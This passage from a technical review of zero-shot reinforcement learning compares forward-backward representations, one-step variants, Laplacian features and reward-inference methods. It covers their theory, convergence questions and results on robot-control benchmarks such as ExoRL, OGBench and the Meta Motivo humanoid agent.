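$$\Delta^{-1} + (\Delta^{-1})^*, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{Id} - \gamma P_{\pi_0},$$

where $P_{\pi_0}$ is the transition matrix under $\pi_0$ and the star denotes the same operator for the time-reversed process. Laplacian features are the smallest eigenfunctions of $\Delta + \Delta^*$. Since $\Delta^{-1}$ is the successor measure of $\pi_0$, the best features average the long-term future with its time reversal, whereas Laplacian features do this with single steps. The two sets agree if the process looks the same forwards and backwards, as a random walk on a ring does. They generally differ if states include speed, because a moving object cannot reverse its speed in one step.

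The two criteria differ on a 12 by 12 grid that wraps around at the edges. The reference policy moves east 25% of the time, west 25%, north 45% and south 5%, and rewards depend only on the cell. The Laplacian criterion makes the slowest east–west wave and the slowest north–south wave equally good features. But the squared advantage, relative to the size of the reward, is 29 for the slowest east–west wave, 7 for the next east–west wave, and 2 for the slowest north–south wave. The drift carries the agent around the grid from south to north whatever it does, so its choices have little effect on rewards that vary from north to south. With room for two waves, Ollivier's criterion would leave out the north–south wave, which the Laplacian criterion would include.

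For small discount factors the conclusion reverses. The agent's return then depends mostly on the immediate reward, so it needs fine detail to compare the actions available in one state. Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the best features, and it is unclear how well the approximation holds when the agent moves far from its reference policy.

Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) build on this analysis in *SUAF* and add a learning method. They split the advantage into the immediate reward, which an agent can often compute exactly, and the delayed part, which they compress into $k$ features. For a fixed reference policy, these features give the smallest possible error in the delayed part, both on average over random rewards and for the worst reward of a given size. Compressing both parts together leaves some error until $k$ reaches $S(A-1)$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number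 of actions. The split makes no difference when rewards depend only on the state, since all actions then have the same immediate reward.

### The case against forward-backward training

Ollivier, who co-invented forward-backward representations, says that these representations have "no reason to be optimal" when the prior on rewards is known. He likens training them to learning a world model, without an explicit distribution over tasks. If one knows which rewards are likely, a representation limited to $d$ numbers should use them for the distinctions that matter for those rewards.

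The analysis also suggests that one could keep the learned $B$ from forward-backward training but train each policy $\pi_z$ directly on the reward $z^\top C^{-1}B$, where $C = \mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^\top]$. The task vector $z$ contains the coefficients from regressing the task's reward on $C^{-1}B$, so under a white-noise prior the best policy for $z$ is the optimal policy for $z^\top C^{-1}B$. Current forward-backward training instead makes $\pi_z$ greedy for $F^\top z$, which gives the same policy only if $F$ is perfect.

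However, the main argument depends on knowing the prior. White noise is easy to work with, but it probably doesn't describe what people want a robot to do, and Ollivier concedes that the priors he can handle may not produce the features one would hope for. He also reports no experiments with his algorithms. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from the feature comparison by Touati and colleagues, where APS, which learns features much as VISR does, did worse on average than forward-backward representations and Laplacian features. Ollivier suggests that these two did well because, of all the methods tested, their features come closest to the best ones near a reference policy.

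## The view that no finite representation serves all rewards

Ollivier asks which rewards a short task vector should serve well. Zheng and colleagues ask how long the vector must be to serve every reward, and prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least one dimension for every state-action pair (a state together with an action available in it). Any smaller representation ignores some rewards completely. They also examine whether forward-backward training converges, and propose a simpler method that avoids the difficulty with convergence.

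### Why an exact representation has to be so large

In a finite environment, a policy's successor measure is a square table with a row and a column for each state-action pair. A table's rank is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. The table $F^\top B$ has rank at most $d$, because each of its rows is a weighted sum of the $d$ rows of $B$. So $F^\top B$ can represent the successor measure exactly only if $d$ is at least the successor measure's rank.

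Zheng and colleagues scale the successor measure so that each row sums to one, which gives $M = (1-\gamma)(\mathrm{Id}-\gamma P)^{-1}$, where $P$ contains the transition probabilities between state-action pairs. The inverse exists if $x - \gamma Px$ is nonzero for every nonzero vector $x$. Each entry of $Px$ is a weighted average of the entries of $x$, and $\gamma$ is less than one, so the largest absolute value in $\gamma Px$ is smaller than the largest in $x$, and the two vectors cannot be equal. $M$ is therefore invertible, so its rank equals the number of state-action pairs for every policy.

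The proof assumes that the data include every state-action pair and that rewards may depend on the action as well as the state. The second assumption makes a large difference. Suppose an environment has one state and 100 actions, all of which lead back to that state. A user could reward any one of the actions, so an exact representation needs 100 dimensions. If rewards depend only on the state, one dimension is enough. Likewise, the four-state environment has nine state-action pairs, but its four-dimensional solution is exact for rewards that depend only on the state.

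Touati and Ollivier had already proved that one dimension per state-action pair is enough, so together the two results show that this is the minimum. A representation of that size compresses nothing, and any invertible matrix can serve as $B$, so $B$ need not contain any information about the environment.

In a continuous environment there are infinitely many state-action pairs, so the exact $F$, $B$ and task vector are infinitely long. Zheng and colleagues conclude that no neural network, however large, can express the exact functions. A network could fit the product $F^\top B$ directly instead of fitting $F$ and $B$ separately, but it would still need an infinitely long task vector as input. This argument rules out an exact representation but not a good approximation. Touati and Ollivier had accepted that no finite $d$ is exact in this case, and they hold that the approximation becomes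 arbitrarily good as $d$ grows.

### Rewards that a smaller representation ignores

When $d$ is smaller than the number of pairs, some nonzero reward has an average product with $B$ of zero over the data. That reward's task vector is zero, so the agent predicts a value of zero for every action. The true optimal values are not all zero, since the Bellman equation allows that only if the reward is zero. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000, so Zheng and colleagues say the error in the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large.

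The error can be "arbitrarily" large only because the reward can be. If rewards stay between −1 and 1, so do the true values on the same scale, and predicting zero is wrong by at most 1. If rewards can grow without limit, so can the errors of any imperfect model, however accurate. The remaining objection is that the agent treats some nonzero rewards as zero, which Touati and Ollivier had conceded in 2021.

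A wrong value also does not always reduce the agent's return. Suppose $B$ is zero in state D, and only D has a reward. An agent that starts in D predicts no reward but still gets the full return, because it can only stay there. An agent that starts in H may lose the full 9.

The result is compatible with the 2021 bound, which limits the lost return to a multiple of the density error $\varepsilon$. If states A and B share one backward vector, the closest model for the policy "go to A and stay" from H splits the time spent in A equally between the two states. It gives A and B densities of 18 each instead of 36 and 0, so the average error over the four states is 9. The bound stops being informative once the error reaches one third, so it holds for this agent but guarantees nothing about its return.

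How much this matters depends on which rewards are likely. Under Ollivier's white-noise prior, hardly any reward has a task vector of exactly zero, but most of a typical reward has no effect on its task vector. With 1,000 state-action pairs and $d = 50$, an average of 95% of the reward's squared size is lost, so the typical case is close to the worst case. Rewards that people write are usually far from white noise. A reward for a robot's forward speed, for example, changes gradually and depends on few quantities, so a moderate number of backward features may describe it well. The theorem does not distinguish between these cases because it involves no probability distribution over rewards.

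### The training loss as a regression on density ratios

Zheng and colleagues also explain what the forward-backward loss estimates. Statisticians often need the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ of two probability distributions from which they can only draw samples. Least-squares importance fitting, a method from 2008 and 2009, fits a function $g$ to this ratio by regression:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[(g(x)-p(x)/q(x))^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[g(x)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[g(x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

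The right-hand side requires only samples from $p$ and $q$. In forward-backward training, $g$ is $F^\top B$, $p$ is the successor measure of the policy $\pi_z$, and $q$ is the data distribution. For "go to A and stay" from H, with data spread equally over the four states, the ratios $p/q$ are 0.4, 3.6, 0 and 0.

Sampling from the successor measure would require running every policy, so the algorithm uses the Bellman equation to replace those samples with one observed transition and the current estimate for the next step. The resulting regression loss matches the one Touati and Ollivier use, up to a constant factor. Forward-backward training is therefore related to fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's values by repeatedly regressing on the reward plus the discounted previous estimate.

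This reading gives another reason not to trust a falling training loss, because the lowest possible loss changes as the policies change during training. The omitted constant is half the average squared ratio. In the example that constant is 1.64, so a perfect fit has a loss of −1.64. For a policy that spent equal time in each of the four states, a perfect fit would have a loss of −0.5.

Density ratios are also useful after training. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) derives a link between successor measures and the ratio of a policy's long-run state distribution to that of the data. Its algorithm uses this link to reweight the data for each new task and works on top of forward-backward representations.

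### Why the usual convergence proof fails

For a fixed policy, the Bellman update is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two estimates multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it therefore has exactly one fixed point, which repeated updates approach from any starting point.

Ordinary Q-learning keeps this property even though its policy changes. The policy maximises the same Q-values that the update passes on, and if two sets of Q-values differ by at most some amount, their maxima differ by no more than that amount. A forward-backward agent chooses actions by maximising $F^\top z$, but the update passes on $F^\top B$ for every later state. A tiny change in $F^\top z$ can therefore switch the chosen action and move all the predicted time from one state to another.

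The proof by Zheng and colleagues compares two representations with identical products $F^\top B$ but different policies. In the four-state environment, the second representation can be the exact solution with the entries for A and D swapped in every forward and backward vector. All products stay the same, so the gap between the two representations is zero. But the task vector's entries are not swapped, so for a reward in A only, the original agent goes from H to A, while the swapped agent picks the action with the most predicted time in D and goes there. After one update, the predictions for staying in H for a step differ, with 8.1 units of later time in A for the original and in D for the swapped version. The update therefore isn't a contraction, because a contraction can't turn a gap of zero into a positive one.

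This result is weaker than it may sound. Zheng and colleagues say that training may still converge and that only the standard proof is unavailable. The failure also has a harmless cause. Swapping the entries of the task vectors as well gives another exact solution, just as good as the original, and an update with several solutions cannot be a contraction. Whether training reaches any of them is an open problem. They suggest that a proof might use other tools, such as the Lefschetz fixed-point theorem or Lyapunov stability.

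### Scaling and shifting the reward

We cannot observe the distance to an exact solution in a large environment, so it helps to have a property that every exact solution must satisfy. Multiplying a reward by a positive number $\nu$ and adding a constant $\xi$ does not change which policies are optimal. On the scale that Zheng and colleagues use, the optimal values change from $Q$ to $\nu Q + \xi$, and the task vector becomes $\nu z_r + \xi z_{\text{one}}$, where $z_{\text{one}}$ is the task vector for a reward of 1 everywhere.

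Suppose A has a reward of 1 and the other states 0, and the value of "go to A" from H is 0.9. With $\nu = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the rewards become 3 in A and 1 elsewhere, so the value should be $2 \times 0.9 + 1 = 2.8$. If a trained agent predicts anything else, its representation is not exact. Passing the test doesn't prove exactness, because a wrong model can also scale and shift values correctly.

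### One step of improvement on the data

One-step forward-backward learning removes the circularity by fixing the policy. It learns $F_\beta(s,a)$ and $B_\beta(s',a')$ for the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, the policy that collected the data. Zheng and colleagues make two changes to the original algorithm:

1. The forward function no longer receives $z$.
2. The next action in the loss comes from the dataset instead of from the policy $\pi_z$.

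Given a reward, the agent computes the task vector as before, $z_r = \mathbb{E}_\rho[r\,B_\beta]$. The product $F_\beta(s,a)^\top z_r$ then estimates how much reward the behaviour policy would collect after action $a$. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which improves on the behaviour policy by one step for each reward. For continuous actions, a separate network learns to pick the action, with an optional penalty for straying from the recorded actions.

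One-step learning solves the convergence problem by giving learning a fixed target, a single table. The singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of independent patterns ordered by size, gives the exact solution. However, fixing the policy does not make the table smaller. The rank argument used only one policy at a time, so one-step learning still needs a dimension for every state-action pair to be exact, and with fewer it ignores some rewards.

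The one-step method also gives up the guarantee of optimality. Suppose the behaviour policy in the four-state environment chooses uniformly at random, and the reward is 1 in A and 0.6 in D. From H, the best plan is to go to A and stay there, for a return of 9. But the random policy soon leaves A and can never leave D, so its values from H are 4.8 for going to A and 5.4 for going to D. The one-step agent therefore goes to D and earns 5.4, even if its representation is perfect. If the data came from a policy that stayed in A and B nine times out of ten, the value of going to A would be 6.7, and the agent would correctly go there.

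### Two very small environments

Zheng and colleagues tested convergence in an environment with three states and three actions. In the first state, one action keeps the agent there, and the other two each lead to a different state that it can never leave. They set $d = 9$, the number of state-action pairs, so that the representation was large enough, and computed the successor measures exactly to avoid sampling noise. They trained each method for 100,000 gradient steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and eight random seeds, and evaluated it on 1,000 random task vectors.

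The forward-backward agent stopped improving at a squared error of about $4\times10^{-2}$ in the density ratios, and at $10^{-4}$ on the scaling and shifting test. The one-step method's errors all fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 steps, and its error on the scaling and shifting test was $5\times10^{-9}$. The claim that the one-step method's errors are $10^5$ times smaller comes from these comparisons.

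Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods had different targets. The forward-backward network had to fit a different table for every task vector and match the optimal policies, whereas the one-step method had to fit one table and match the one-step improvement. The scaling test is also nearly automatic for the one-step method because its forward function doesn't depend on $z$. Its predictions are therefore linear in $z$, and only the predicted total time can be wrong.

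Part of the forward-backward agent's test error may come from the softened policies used in training. A softened policy concentrates more on the best action when all rewards double, so its values do not exactly double, even after perfect training. Zheng and colleagues tried several degrees of softening, and the error never disappeared.

They also varied the learning rate, the type of network and the loss, and repeated the experiment on a ring of five states with random transitions. The forward-backward agent never reached an exact solution, but its policies were fairly good, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the optimal policy of about 0.01. If the optimal policy always takes the same action in a state, this corresponds to taking that action about 99% of the time.

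### Results on robot benchmarks

The larger comparison covers ten simulated domains. Four come from ExoRL, with five million transitions for pretraining. The other six come from OGBench, a set of goal-reaching tasks for a robot arm or a robot walking in a maze. Their data contain a million transitions from a noisy expert. The agents inferred each task vector from 100,000 transitions labelled with rewards. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented all the methods because earlier publications had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks.

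The table shows average returns for ExoRL (at most 1,000, or 250 for the Jaco arm) and success rates in percent for OGBench. The last column gives the best result among five other methods. One of them, ICVF, learns features by modelling where an agent would go when pursuing each of many goals.

| Domain | Forward-backward | One-step | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 (ICVF) |
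| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 (ICVF) |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 (ICVF) |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 23 (ICVF) |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 (HILP) |
| Maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 29 (ICVF) |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 (HILP) |
| Scene with several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 (HILP) |
| Cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 (TD-JEPA) |
| Scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 (TD-JEPA) |

The one-step method was best or within 5% of the best in five domains. The abstract gives an average improvement of 24% in zero-shot performance without naming the comparison, while the caption of the results table gives a factor of 1.4 over forward-backward training. The ten ratios in the table average 1.43, or 1.30 without the quadruped. The difference between the two methods clearly exceeds the variation between seeds only on the cheetah, the quadruped and the Jaco arm.

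On the state-based OGBench tasks, both methods did worse than the best methods that learn distances to goals or model goal-directed behaviour. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a sparse goal reward reduces the task vector to a single backward vector. Their forward-backward baseline was also weak. The forward-backward agent that Jajoo and colleagues tested, with 512 features instead of 50, scored about twice as high on the walker and the quadruped. The settings differ in other ways too, but the quadruped result may partly reflect the weak baseline.

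Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the agents with real rewards on two tasks, quadruped jumping and one of the object scenes. Starting from the one-step policy was on average 40% more sample-efficient than starting from the forward-backward policy, and 2.25 times as efficient as training from scratch. All agents eventually reached the same level of performance. Two tasks are too few to show that the advantage is general.

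### What the dispute is about

The 2021 and 2026 results on representation size are consistent, so there is no real dispute about the mathematics. Convergence is an open theoretical question.

The size theorem does little to settle whether training policies that aim to be optimal for each reward is worth the instability it brings, or whether one reliable step from the data is enough. When Zheng and colleagues varied $d$ from 25 to 512 in four domains, a larger $d$ did not consistently improve the one-step agent. They suggest that every finite $d$ gives a low-rank approximation and that some sizes happen to give better ones. If so, the number of dimensions was not what mainly limited performance on these tasks, even though all the sizes were far too small for an exact representation.

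A method that improves on the behaviour policy only once has an obvious weakness in its dependence on the data, but there is little evidence that poor data harms it more than other methods. In two mazes, both methods did worse with data from highly suboptimal trajectories, while poorer coverage made little difference to either. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already found that zero-shot methods do worse on small datasets with little variety. Conservative training, which keeps value estimates low for actions that the data don't support, improved results on poor datasets and did not worsen them on good ones.

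The one-step method also had its largest advantage on the quadruped, with data collected by an exploration algorithm rather than an expert. Zheng and colleagues still expect its policies to fall short on tasks that take several steps of improvement to reach the optimal values, but their benchmarks do not separate those tasks from others.

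## How close to optimal the agents come in tests

Cetin and colleagues define a behavioral foundation model as an agent that can produce approximately optimal policies for any reward function. In theory, an approximately correct forward-backward representation gives approximately optimal policies. But the bound on the lost return is informative only when the training error is very small, so researchers have to measure the loss in experiments. The measured loss varies widely with the training data, the test rewards and the baseline agent.

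### How the tests work

Researchers usually train the zero-shot agent for a fixed number of steps on transitions that an exploration algorithm collected in a simulator without rewards. They then choose a reward function, for example one that rewards a simulated two-legged walker for moving forward, and label about 10,000 stored states with it. The agent computes a task vector from the labeled states. The researchers run the corresponding policy for several episodes and average its return.

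Nobody knows the optimal return for most of these tasks, so researchers usually compare zero-shot agents with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained on the same transitions with reward labels added. Touati and colleagues used TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. A score of 85% on their scale means 85% of TD3's return, which may be far from optimal.

When the data are poor, a zero-shot agent and TD3 both do badly, so the ratio of their returns can stay high. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, trained forward-backward agents on random samples of 100,000 transitions. The agents' interquartile mean return (the average of the middle half of the scores) was 99, compared with 256 on the full datasets. They still reached 80% of TD3's return on the same small samples.

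People also choose the test rewards, and tend to choose simple ones. The cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane, has four tasks in the comparison by Touati and colleagues: walking and running, forwards and backwards. Each reward grows with speed in one direction, up to a limit of 2 metres per second for walking and 10 for running. In principle, an agent whose only feature was forward speed could do well on all four. We could not tell from its scores how well it would do on a reward for keeping the back foot off the ground.

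Adding more tasks of the same kind would give a better estimate of the average return on such tasks but would not find the worst case. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach proved that an agent with a short task vector completely ignores some nonzero rewards, and a dozen locomotion tasks are very unlikely to include one of those.

### The first systematic comparison

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with successor features whose underlying features were learned in ten different ways. The tests covered 13 tasks in four simulated environments: reaching 20 goals in a maze, and four tasks each for a walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. For each environment they used three ExoRL datasets, each collected by a different exploration algorithm. With ten random seeds for each combination, this came to about 4,000 runs.

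The feature learners ranged from an untrained network to Laplacian eigenfunctions. Several learned to predict parts of a single step, such as the next state or the action that led to it. One learned a low-rank model of the one-step transition probabilities, and another learned to compress the state and reconstruct it. All methods used the same network sizes, 50 features (100 in the maze) and a million training steps. Touati and colleagues tuned these settings by hand on the walker with one of the datasets and reused them in the other locomotion environments.

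Scores are percentages of TD3's score on the same task and dataset, averaged over tasks and then over environments. The forward-backward agent reached 81% overall. The often-quoted 85% is its score on one dataset, collected with random network distillation (RND), an exploration method that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Laplacian features came second, with 74% overall.

The table gives average returns on the RND dataset for five of the eleven methods. The maximum return for each task is 1,000.

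| Environment | Forward-backward | Laplacian | Low-rank transitions | Next-state prediction | Untrained features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 710 | 707 | 759 | 8 | 9 |
| Walker | 654 | 613 | 640 | 527 | 258 |
| Cheetah | 513 | 242 | 13 | 267 | 230 |
| Quadruped | 606 | 505 | 403 | 702 | 685 |

The forward-backward agent was not always the best, but it was the only one of the five that did reasonably well everywhere. On the quadruped, untrained features beat it on all four tasks. The quadruped's rewards are apparently so easy to express that almost any set of features will do, so this environment is a poor test of learned features. The differences between the methods are much clearer in the maze.

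The dataset mattered about as much as the method. In the maze, the same forward-backward agent scored 710, 410 or 326, depending on which exploration algorithm had collected the data. Its score for making the quadruped stand ranged from 924 to 287, and TD3 also did badly on the dataset where the agent scored lowest. Touati and colleagues note that their experiments were small and all the environments were deterministic, so the ranking of the methods might change where outcomes are random.

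### Where later results stand

Published scores for the same method differ a lot between studies. On the walker in ExoRL, the forward-backward agent averaged 654 in the table above, 764 in the tests by Jajoo and colleagues, and 400 in those by Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach. These differences are larger than most gaps between methods within a study, so it is safer to compare methods that the same group trained.

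*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, October 2026) reports one such comparison, with five kinds of features and three random seeds. The agents inferred their task vectors by ordinary regression. The first column of the table gives the average return on 20 control tasks, again out of 1,000, and the other columns give success rates on nine OGBench domains.

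| Method | Control tasks | OGBench, from states (%) | OGBench, from images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 553 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
| TD-JEPA | 614 | 32.6 | 35.7 |
| HILP | 505 | 31.1 | 33.4 |
| ICVF | 582 | 25.8 | 23.2 |
| Laplacian | not tested | 13.0 | 24.5 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The forward-backward agent scored 938 for making the walker stand, 353 for making it run, and −43 for moving a point mass to a goal along a long route. On OGBench, it succeeded 78% of the time in a medium-sized maze but only 2% when it had to move two cubes.

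These low success rates partly reflect the difficulty of the benchmark. Tu and colleagues also trained a goal-conditioned version of HILP, which is given the goal at test time, and it succeeded only 37.7% of the time. The zero-shot version succeeded 31.1% of the time, about four fifths as often. That ratio is close to the 81% that Touati and colleagues found for a different method on different tasks.

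### Small and narrow datasets

Part of the shortfall arises during training, from actions missing from the data. No observation can correct the estimated values of these actions, and because the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick overestimated ones.

Suppose that, in the four-state environment, the reward is 1 in A and the data contain no moves from H to B. From H, going to A is worth 9 and going to B is worth 7.3, but if the network estimates 9.8 for B, the agent will choose B. Training will also use 0.9 × 9.8 = 8.8 as the target for the value of staying in H for one step, which is really 8.1.

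Jeen and colleagues observed this effect in a maze. As they made the dataset smaller or less varied, the predicted values rose while the actual returns fell. Their remedy, which they adapted from conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the forward-backward loss:

$$\alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s,z,\,a\sim\mu}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top z\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z,\,(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top z\big]\Big),$$

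where $\mu$ favours the actions with the highest current estimates. The penalty lowers the values of those actions and raises the values of recorded ones, for all task vectors drawn in training. (A further term keeps $\mu$ from concentrating on a single action.) A second variant applies the same penalty to the predicted visits $F^\top B$ instead of the values.

A maze dataset with every leftward move removed illustrates the difference. It still contained all the moves the agent needed to reach two test goals. The ordinary forward-backward agent reached neither goal, and the agent with the value penalty reached both.

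On the samples of 100,000 transitions, the penalty on values raised the interquartile mean from 99 to 148, and the penalty on visits raised it to 136. The two variants beat CQL itself, which had trained on each task's reward, by 20% and 11% respectively. On the full datasets, the penalties raised the mean only slightly, from 256 to 267 and 271. Neither variant learned much from 100,000 transitions of random behaviour.

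Data from agents that were already trying to do one task are a harder case. On six such datasets from D4RL, the plain forward-backward agent reached only 10% of CQL's score. The penalties raised this to between 55% and 70%. Cetin and colleagues traced the failure to the way in which the policy learns, and replaced that step with advantage-weighted regression. The policy then learns to imitate recorded actions, with a weight proportional to

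$$\exp\big(A(s,a,z)/\beta\big),$$

where $A(s,a,z)$ is the estimated advantage of the action for task $z$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the better actions dominate. With this change and a nonlinear task vector, their agent matched IQL and XQL, two standard offline algorithms that had full access to the rewards. In several other environments, the new policy step made the difference between near-zero and satisfactory returns.

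The forward-backward representation was therefore not the main obstacle on D4RL. However, parity on datasets with one reward each is weak evidence about performance on other rewards, as with the D4RL results of Jajoo and colleagues.

### Negative visit counts and more expressive networks

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, examined the learned functions directly. (This is not the Zheng of the one-step method.) A successor measure adds up time spent in states, so its density can never be negative. On two walker tasks, the plain forward-backward agent predicted many negative densities, and others that were far too large. Jeen and colleagues' penalty on visits moved the predictions towards a plausible range but left many errors.

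Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues blame unseen actions and networks that are too simple for the task. Their method, BREEZE, makes three changes:

- A separate network estimates the value of each state from recorded actions only. Its loss weights an estimate that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is too high, so it approaches the value of the best recorded action. This estimate replaces the value of the policy's own next action in the part of the loss that trains $F^\top z$.
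- The policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by removing noise in several steps. It can represent several distinct good actions in one state, whereas a typical policy network represents one action plus noise. The agent draws several candidates and takes the one with the highest $F^\top z$.
- $F$ and $B$ use attention, the mechanism behind language models, in place of plain layers.

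BREEZE beat the plain forward-backward agent on all 12 combinations of robot and full ExoRL dataset, though often only slightly. With RND data, the score rose from 661 to 693 on the walker and from 671 to 725 on the quadruped. With 100,000 transitions, the gains were much larger, from 264 to 525 on the walker and from 176 to 474 on the quadruped. On the Jaco robot arm, the best score with any full dataset was 132 out of a possible 250, well short of optimal.

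These scores are the best each method reached at any point in training. Someone who trains an agent before the rewards exist cannot use such scores to choose when to stop, so the results overstate how well all the methods would do, especially the unstable ones.

Ablations, which removed one change at a time, gave mixed results. With the RND data, removing the diffusion policy cut the quadruped's score from 725 to 530 but raised the walker's from 693 to 707. Enlarging the original networks did not help, so their design seems to matter more than their size.

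### Linear compression of the reward

The usual task vector is linear in the reward, and Cetin and colleagues argue that this blurs rewards that depend on precise positions. They also point out a problem with discount factors near 1, where the successor measure mostly reflects the distribution of states that a policy visits in the long run. This distribution differs from policy to policy, but a plain forward-backward agent has to represent all of these distributions with the same features $B(s)$.

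Their remedy, autoregressive features, computes the task vector in stages, four or eight in the experiments. Touati and Ollivier's optimality theorem still holds, although training becomes noisier. The agent needs several passes through the network to compute the vector, but it does this only once, when it receives the reward.

The gains were moderate. Goal-reaching with the Jaco arm improved by 15%, and the features helped mainly on tasks that need spatial precision or differ greatly from the behaviour in the data. Cetin and colleagues conclude that expressivity is "not a key limiting factor" in the environments they tested.

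This is compatible with the BREEZE results because BREEZE uses more expressive networks and policies but keeps the linear task vector, while Cetin and colleagues made the task vector nonlinear. Together, the results suggest that agents on these benchmarks lose more performance from inaccurate values and policies than from the linear compression of the reward.

### Reward inference by least squares

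The agent can also lose return after training, when it turns a reward into a task vector. Least-squares regression gives little weight to states that are rare in the data, even if they have the highest rewards.

An example in the four-state environment shows how much this can reduce the return. One feature is 1 everywhere, and the other is −1 in A, 1 in D and 0 in H and B. The data consist of 60% A, 5% D and 35% H and B. The reward is 0.4 in A, 1 in D and 0 elsewhere. Regression gives a reconstructed reward of about 0.33 in A, 0.24 in H and B, and 0.15 in D, which wrongly ranks A above D. Starting from H, an agent that is optimal for the reconstructed reward goes to A and earns 3.6, although going to D would earn 9.

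Tu and colleagues bound the loss from this step. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the reconstructed one. If the agent acts optimally for $\hat r$, it loses at most

$$\lVert \Delta M\rVert_1 \cdot \lVert \hat r - r\rVert_\infty,$$

where the first factor adds up, over all states, the differences between the times that the agent and an optimal policy spend there, from the worst starting state. In the example, the factors are 18 and 0.85, so the bound is 15.2, compared with an actual loss of 5.4. The first factor shows that a badly reconstructed reward does no harm if it leads the agent to the same states.

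The optimal policy's visits are unknown, so their method, BLS, uses a substitute. It divides the labelled states into a high-reward set $G$ and a set $N$ of all the others, starts from the regression result $\hat z$, and minimises

$$\log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-\varphi(s)^\top z} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{\varphi(s)^\top z} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\varphi(s)^\top z - \varphi(s)^\top \hat z)^2\big].$$

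The first two terms raise the lowest reconstructed rewards in $G$ and lower the highest ones in $N$. The last term keeps the reconstruction close to that of ordinary regression. In the example, with D as the only state in $G$ and a small enough $\lambda$, the method would again rank D above A. Its 500 gradient steps take about a second, which is more computation than a single regression, but it leaves all the networks unchanged and needs no new experience.

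The new task vectors raised the average success rate on OGBench from 32.6% to 45.3% for TD-JEPA, from 31.1% to 39.1% for HILP, and from 40.8% to 44.8% for the forward-backward agent. This brought the zero-shot HILP agent level with the goal-conditioned one. On the 20 control tasks, the average return over four kinds of features rose from 563 to 619. But with images as input, ICVF did not improve, and performance fell on some individual tasks.

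Their test with different feature dimensions is also relevant to the dispute over representation size. They trained HILP in one maze with between 25 and 1,000 features and kept the number of reward labels fixed. With ordinary regression, the success rate fell from 74% at 50 features to 9% at 500. With BLS, it stayed between 80% and 88% at every size. The larger representations still contained good policies, but ordinary regression no longer found them. This is consistent with Touati and Ollivier's result that the loss from estimating a task vector can grow with $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $N$ is the number of labelled samples.

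Users of BLS still have to know whether their reward is sparse or dense, because sparse rewards worked best with a small $\lambda$ and dense rewards with a large one. Tu and colleagues also say that their new loss terms are only an empirical substitute for matching the optimal policy's visits.

### Meta Motivo and the use of human motion

The largest published systems control humanoid bodies. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta Motivo, an agent trained to control a simulated human body with 23 actuated parts. A user can give it a reward, a pose to reach or a movement to follow.

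A humanoid falls over easily, so undirected exploration rarely produces useful data. Tirinzoni and colleagues add that, when the data cover the environment poorly, forward-backward training tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about. With a finite $d$, little in the training determines which behaviours the agent should learn well. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) also treats these limitations as a serious obstacle to using plain forward-backward training on humanoids.

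Meta Motivo therefore also learns from AMASS, a large collection of human motion-capture recordings. The recordings contain only body states, without actions or rewards. Training combines them with the forward-backward method as follows:

1. The algorithm turns each recording into a task vector by averaging the backward function over its states, $z_\tau = \frac1n\sum_i B(s_i)$.
2. A discriminator, which is a network that tells two sources of data apart, receives a state and a task vector. It learns to distinguish the states in the recordings from those that the agent's own policies visit.
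3. A second value function $Q$ estimates how well each action will keep the agent in states that the discriminator takes for recorded ones.
4. Each policy learns to maximise $F(s,a,z)^\top z + \alpha\,Q(s,a,z)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the imitation.

The agent trains in the simulator, so it does not depend on a fixed dataset of transitions. It draws its practice task vectors from the encoded recordings, states it has reached, and the whole sphere of possible vectors. This gives it extra practice on human movements and on poses it can reach.

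Tirinzoni and colleagues report that, in their own tests, Meta Motivo was competitive with methods trained for a specific task and better than other unsupervised agents. Tu and colleagues later tested five released versions, which differ only in their random seeds, on 45 reward functions. On a scale where an expert scores 1, the agents averaged 0.50 with ordinary regression and 0.61 with a formula from the original work. The formula multiplies each state's contribution by $e^{10r(s)}$, so the multiplier for a state with a reward of 1 is about 150 times that for a state with a reward of 0.5. Starting from that result, BLS raised the average to 0.70.

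Success at reaching a pose depended even more on how the user specified the task. The agent succeeded in 50% of 50 cases when the task vector was the backward function of the target pose, but in 14% when the agent inferred the vector by regression from a reward for being close to the pose. BLS raised the 50% success rate only to 52%.

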